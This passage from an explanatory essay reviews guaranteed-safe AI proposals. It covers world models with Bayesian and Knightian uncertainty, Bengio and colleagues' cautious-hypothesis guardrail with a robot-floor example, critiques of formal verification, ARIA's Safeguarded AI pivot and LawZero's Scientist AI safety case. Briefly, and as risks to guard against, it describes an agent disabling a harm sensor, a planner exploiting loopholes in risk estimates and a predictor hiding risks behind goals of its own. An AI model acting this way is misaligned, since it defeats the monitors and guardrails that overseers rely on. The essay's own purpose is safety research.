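Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to represent two kinds of uncertainty about itself. With Bayesian uncertainty, the designer assigns probabilities to several candidate models. With Knightian uncertainty, the designer has no basis for assigning probabilities and instead lists the possibilities. The verifier must then show that the system is safe under each one, as in a robust Markov decision process. They suggest treating human behaviour as Knightian uncertainty, represented by a set of possible reactions.

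They also give a simple formula for the effect of model error. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan of n steps is safe according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan should then be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 99% confidence over 1,000 steps, ε must be at most about 0.00001.

The formula has the same form as the overlap bound in the simulation lemma, and it also needs an error rate supplied from outside. An error rate measured on typical steps may be far too low for a planner that searches for plans whose value the model overestimates.

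### A bound from the most cautious plausible hypothesis

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a bound on the true probability of harm without knowing which hypothesis about the world is true. They start with a list of hypotheses, each with a prior probability. Bayes' rule turns the priors into posterior probabilities as data arrive. A guardrail then blocks an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts too high a risk.

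To decide what counts as plausible, the program ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability. It keeps a hypothesis if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Let ρ be the probability of failure that the designer will accept for the bound. The theorem requires

α < ρ × (prior probability of the true hypothesis).

With probability at least 1 − ρ, the plausible set then contains the true hypothesis at all times, so the true risk of any action is at most the highest risk that any hypothesis in the set predicts.

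The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. On average this quantity never rises as data arrive, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/ρ times its starting value is at most ρ. If it never does, the posterior of the true hypothesis stays above ρ times its prior, and therefore above α. Since the total in the rule can't exceed 1, the true hypothesis then stays in the set.

### Three hypotheses about a floor

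Suppose the robot beside the ledge is about to walk a ten-step route, and its designers accept at most a 1% risk of a fall. They consider three hypotheses about the floor. The robot first takes 300 practice steps on the same floor, away from the ledge, without slipping.

| Floor | Slip rate per step | Risk on the route | Prior | Posterior after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.0001 | 0.10% | 60% | 71.9% |
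| Damp | 0.001 | 0.996% | 30% | 27.5% |
| Oily | 0.01 | 9.6% | 10% | 0.6% |

The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.40%, so a guardrail that uses the average lets the robot go.

Suppose the designers of the cautious guardrail accept a 5% chance that the bound fails. For the guarantee to cover an oily floor, they need α below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and they choose 0.004. The oily hypothesis has a posterior of 0.006, so it stays in the set and the guardrail blocks the route. After 350 practice steps without a slip, its posterior falls to 0.0037 and it drops out. The highest remaining risk is 0.996%, so the guardrail allows the route. If the floor is oily, the robot has about a 3% chance of taking 350 steps without a slip. The theorem's 5% limit covers this possibility and every other way the data could rule out the true hypothesis.

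With α = 0.01, the oily hypothesis would already have dropped out after 300 steps. The theorem would then allow a failure probability of just over 10% if the floor is oily.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a less cautious rule when the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The rule uses the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior and predicted risk. From some point on, this hypothesis predicts at least the true risk, but the theorem doesn't establish when. In the example, the rule picks the damp-floor hypothesis after 300 steps and lets the robot go, which is too early if the floor is oily.

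### The price of the bound

The bound requires the true hypothesis to be on the list. Suppose the floor is dry except for a puddle beside the ledge. None of the three hypotheses describes this, and the practice steps increasingly support the dry one. With enough practice steps, the bound falls to 0.10% however dangerous the puddle is.

A longer list of hypotheses is more likely to include the true one, but each hypothesis gets less prior probability. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses and ρ = 5%, α must be below 0.00005. A hypothesis with a posterior of only 0.01% can then block an action.

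Bengio and colleagues measured this tradeoff in a simulated gambling game with ten levers. The agent could observe ten yes-or-no features of each lever but not which features paid out, so there were 1,024 hypotheses. Each episode lasted up to 25 pulls but ended early if a payout exceeded a threshold and the machine exploded. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were common. Intermediate values did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, a 5% failure probability again requires α below about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

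At larger values of α, the bound was still at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem requires, but mostly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, the bound was usually too low.

The game was an easy test because the list of hypotheses was short and included the true one. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute posteriors for realistic hypotheses, how to find the most cautious plausible hypothesis quickly, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

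A cautious set also helps when an agent could tamper with the record of harm. The hypotheses "the alarm sounds when someone gets hurt" and "the alarm sounds when the sensor registers an injury" fit the data equally well until the sensor fails. With a small enough α, both are likely to remain in the set. If the hypothesis about someone getting hurt also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to disable the sensor.

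### Cells, people and narrower claims

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the most worrying AI threats are too complex to model. Predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it in a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations in 2022 modeled a minimal cell of two billion atoms for 20 simulated minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Measuring the starting state is also difficult, since a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that such a model would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

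In a reply published with Dickson's essay, a reader points out that some of the proposals are much narrower, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about the machine, but doesn't require simulating a body. This argument holds for known pathogens, but Dickson also quotes a more ambitious passage in which Dalrymple and colleagues want to bound the risk of harmful uses for any sequence, which a list of forbidden sequences can't do.

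Proponents would handle human behaviour by modelling a wide set of possible reactions instead of predicting one. This can work for a robot. If people move at no more than 3 metres per second and the robot stops within half a second, it can keep 1.5 metres away plus its own stopping distance, without having to infer what anyone is thinking.

The same approach is much harder to apply to a chatbot. Dickson notes that a user could put the chatbot's answer in a political speech or email it to anyone in the world. Some possible reaction to almost any text could lead to harm, so a verifier that considered every reaction would reject nearly everything. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Nora Ammann posted in 2025, asks how anyone could construct a set that reliably covers human psychology. A useful set has to leave out some reactions, and the designer has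 to justify leaving them out.

Dickson also criticizes the proponents for promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can allow a small probability of harm. This makes the goal more realistic, but the designer must estimate the probability accurately, which requires a calibrated model.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would have to predict the world well, so an accurate enough world model must be possible. That doesn't show that the model would be accurate enough for a safety proof, because a proof has to cover everything the system might do, while an attacker needs correct predictions for only one plan that works.

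### Checking a proof against the world

According to Dickson, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the Mars rover *Perseverance*'s onboard software fail during landing. The proof did not cover the physical landing or a faulty transistor. By the figures he cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

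Harm can also come through a channel the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. One remedy they describe is to extend the proofs to sensors and chips, and to build hardware that reveals tampering. This closes the known gap, but the extended model may still leave out other channels.

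Proponents also suggest checking the world model while the system runs. A self-driving car, for example, would have a monitor that tests whether the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup controller that takes over if they don't. The backup would have a more limited safety specification and rely on weaker assumptions. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls such monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

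The two are compatible if the guarantee applies only while certain assumptions hold. For instance, a proof might cover driving only on a dry road, with a sensor to detect rain. As with Cao and Bansal's filter, timing is a problem, because the first sign of a wrong assumption may be the accident itself. A monitor also can't detect a change in something it doesn't measure.

A correct proof might describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson points out that an owner can't easily tell whether their device matches the one in the proof, down to its circuits, and that a user of an online chatbot can't check at all. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) treats this as an open problem and says that others need good reason to believe a proof is about the system in question.

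Proponents reply that every method for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets other people examine those assumptions. This is a good reason to prefer a model that experts can read to one that is a neural network, but it does not show that experts will notice what the model leaves out.

### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to run from 2024 to the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan was to show that AI could control systems such as energy networks under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" checking its decisions. ARIA hoped this would build international agreement to deploy powerful AI only with such gatekeepers.

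The plan had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA intended to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning, but stopped the selection in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the required abilities. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

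ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems, though existing projects continued. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. In May 2026 Ammann, who had taken over as director, published a revised plan that moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. She writes that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

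The tools should eventually let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together, while people review the assumptions. Ammann still wants the tools to represent Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty and to support monitoring at run time. One applications team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Using AI to manage those supply chains under a guarantee remains a goal.

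The first applications are now in cybersecurity. By late 2026, ARIA was inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs under stated assumptions about attackers, and it planned to have a separate team attack each product. Ammann cites an earlier US programme, HACMS, as evidence that this can work. The software components verified under HACMS withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter.

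The change fits one of Dickson's arguments. He accepts that AI can help with proofs but doubts that it will soon help much with modelling the physical world. Software needs much less of that modelling, because a program's code already describes exactly what the program does, and a verifier can check the code directly against a specification. The new focus therefore makes success more likely but will provide less evidence about whether anyone can model people or biology well enough.

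### LawZero's safety case

LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, is developing an AI system called Scientist AI. The system is built around a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. A separate guardrail uses these estimates to withhold answers or block actions that look too dangerous. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that the predictor itself is unlikely to be dangerous.

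The concern is that ordinary training can give an AI system goals of its own, which might lead it to hide risks. The design should prevent this in two ways. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world.

To state the theorem, they group all possible predictors into bands by how well they meet the training objective. A predictor is dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit. The theorem says that

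probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The bound follows by simple algebra once C is limited, so the safety case depends on how small R and C are. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false predictions, and that C is small because nothing in training favours such coordination. They give no measured values for a working system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the case is not an absolute guarantee and rests on assumptions, which LawZero has proposed experiments to test.

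The theorem also uses the posterior probability of harm, which averages over hypotheses, whereas the 2024 bound uses the highest risk among the plausible hypotheses. In the floor example, that average was 0.40%, so even if a predictor matched the posterior exactly, the robot could still walk onto an oily floor. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee is relative to the posterior and not to the truth.

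The theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by limited data or computation, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. Model exploitation involves both problems, because a planner can search for actions whose danger an honest predictor underestimates.

Much of the system has not been built yet. The paper sets requirements for the program that separates claims from facts but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it would use computing resources donated by the chip maker Nvidia to train and evaluate core components at scale. The experiments on LawZero's research page tested existing language models and found that they could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity.
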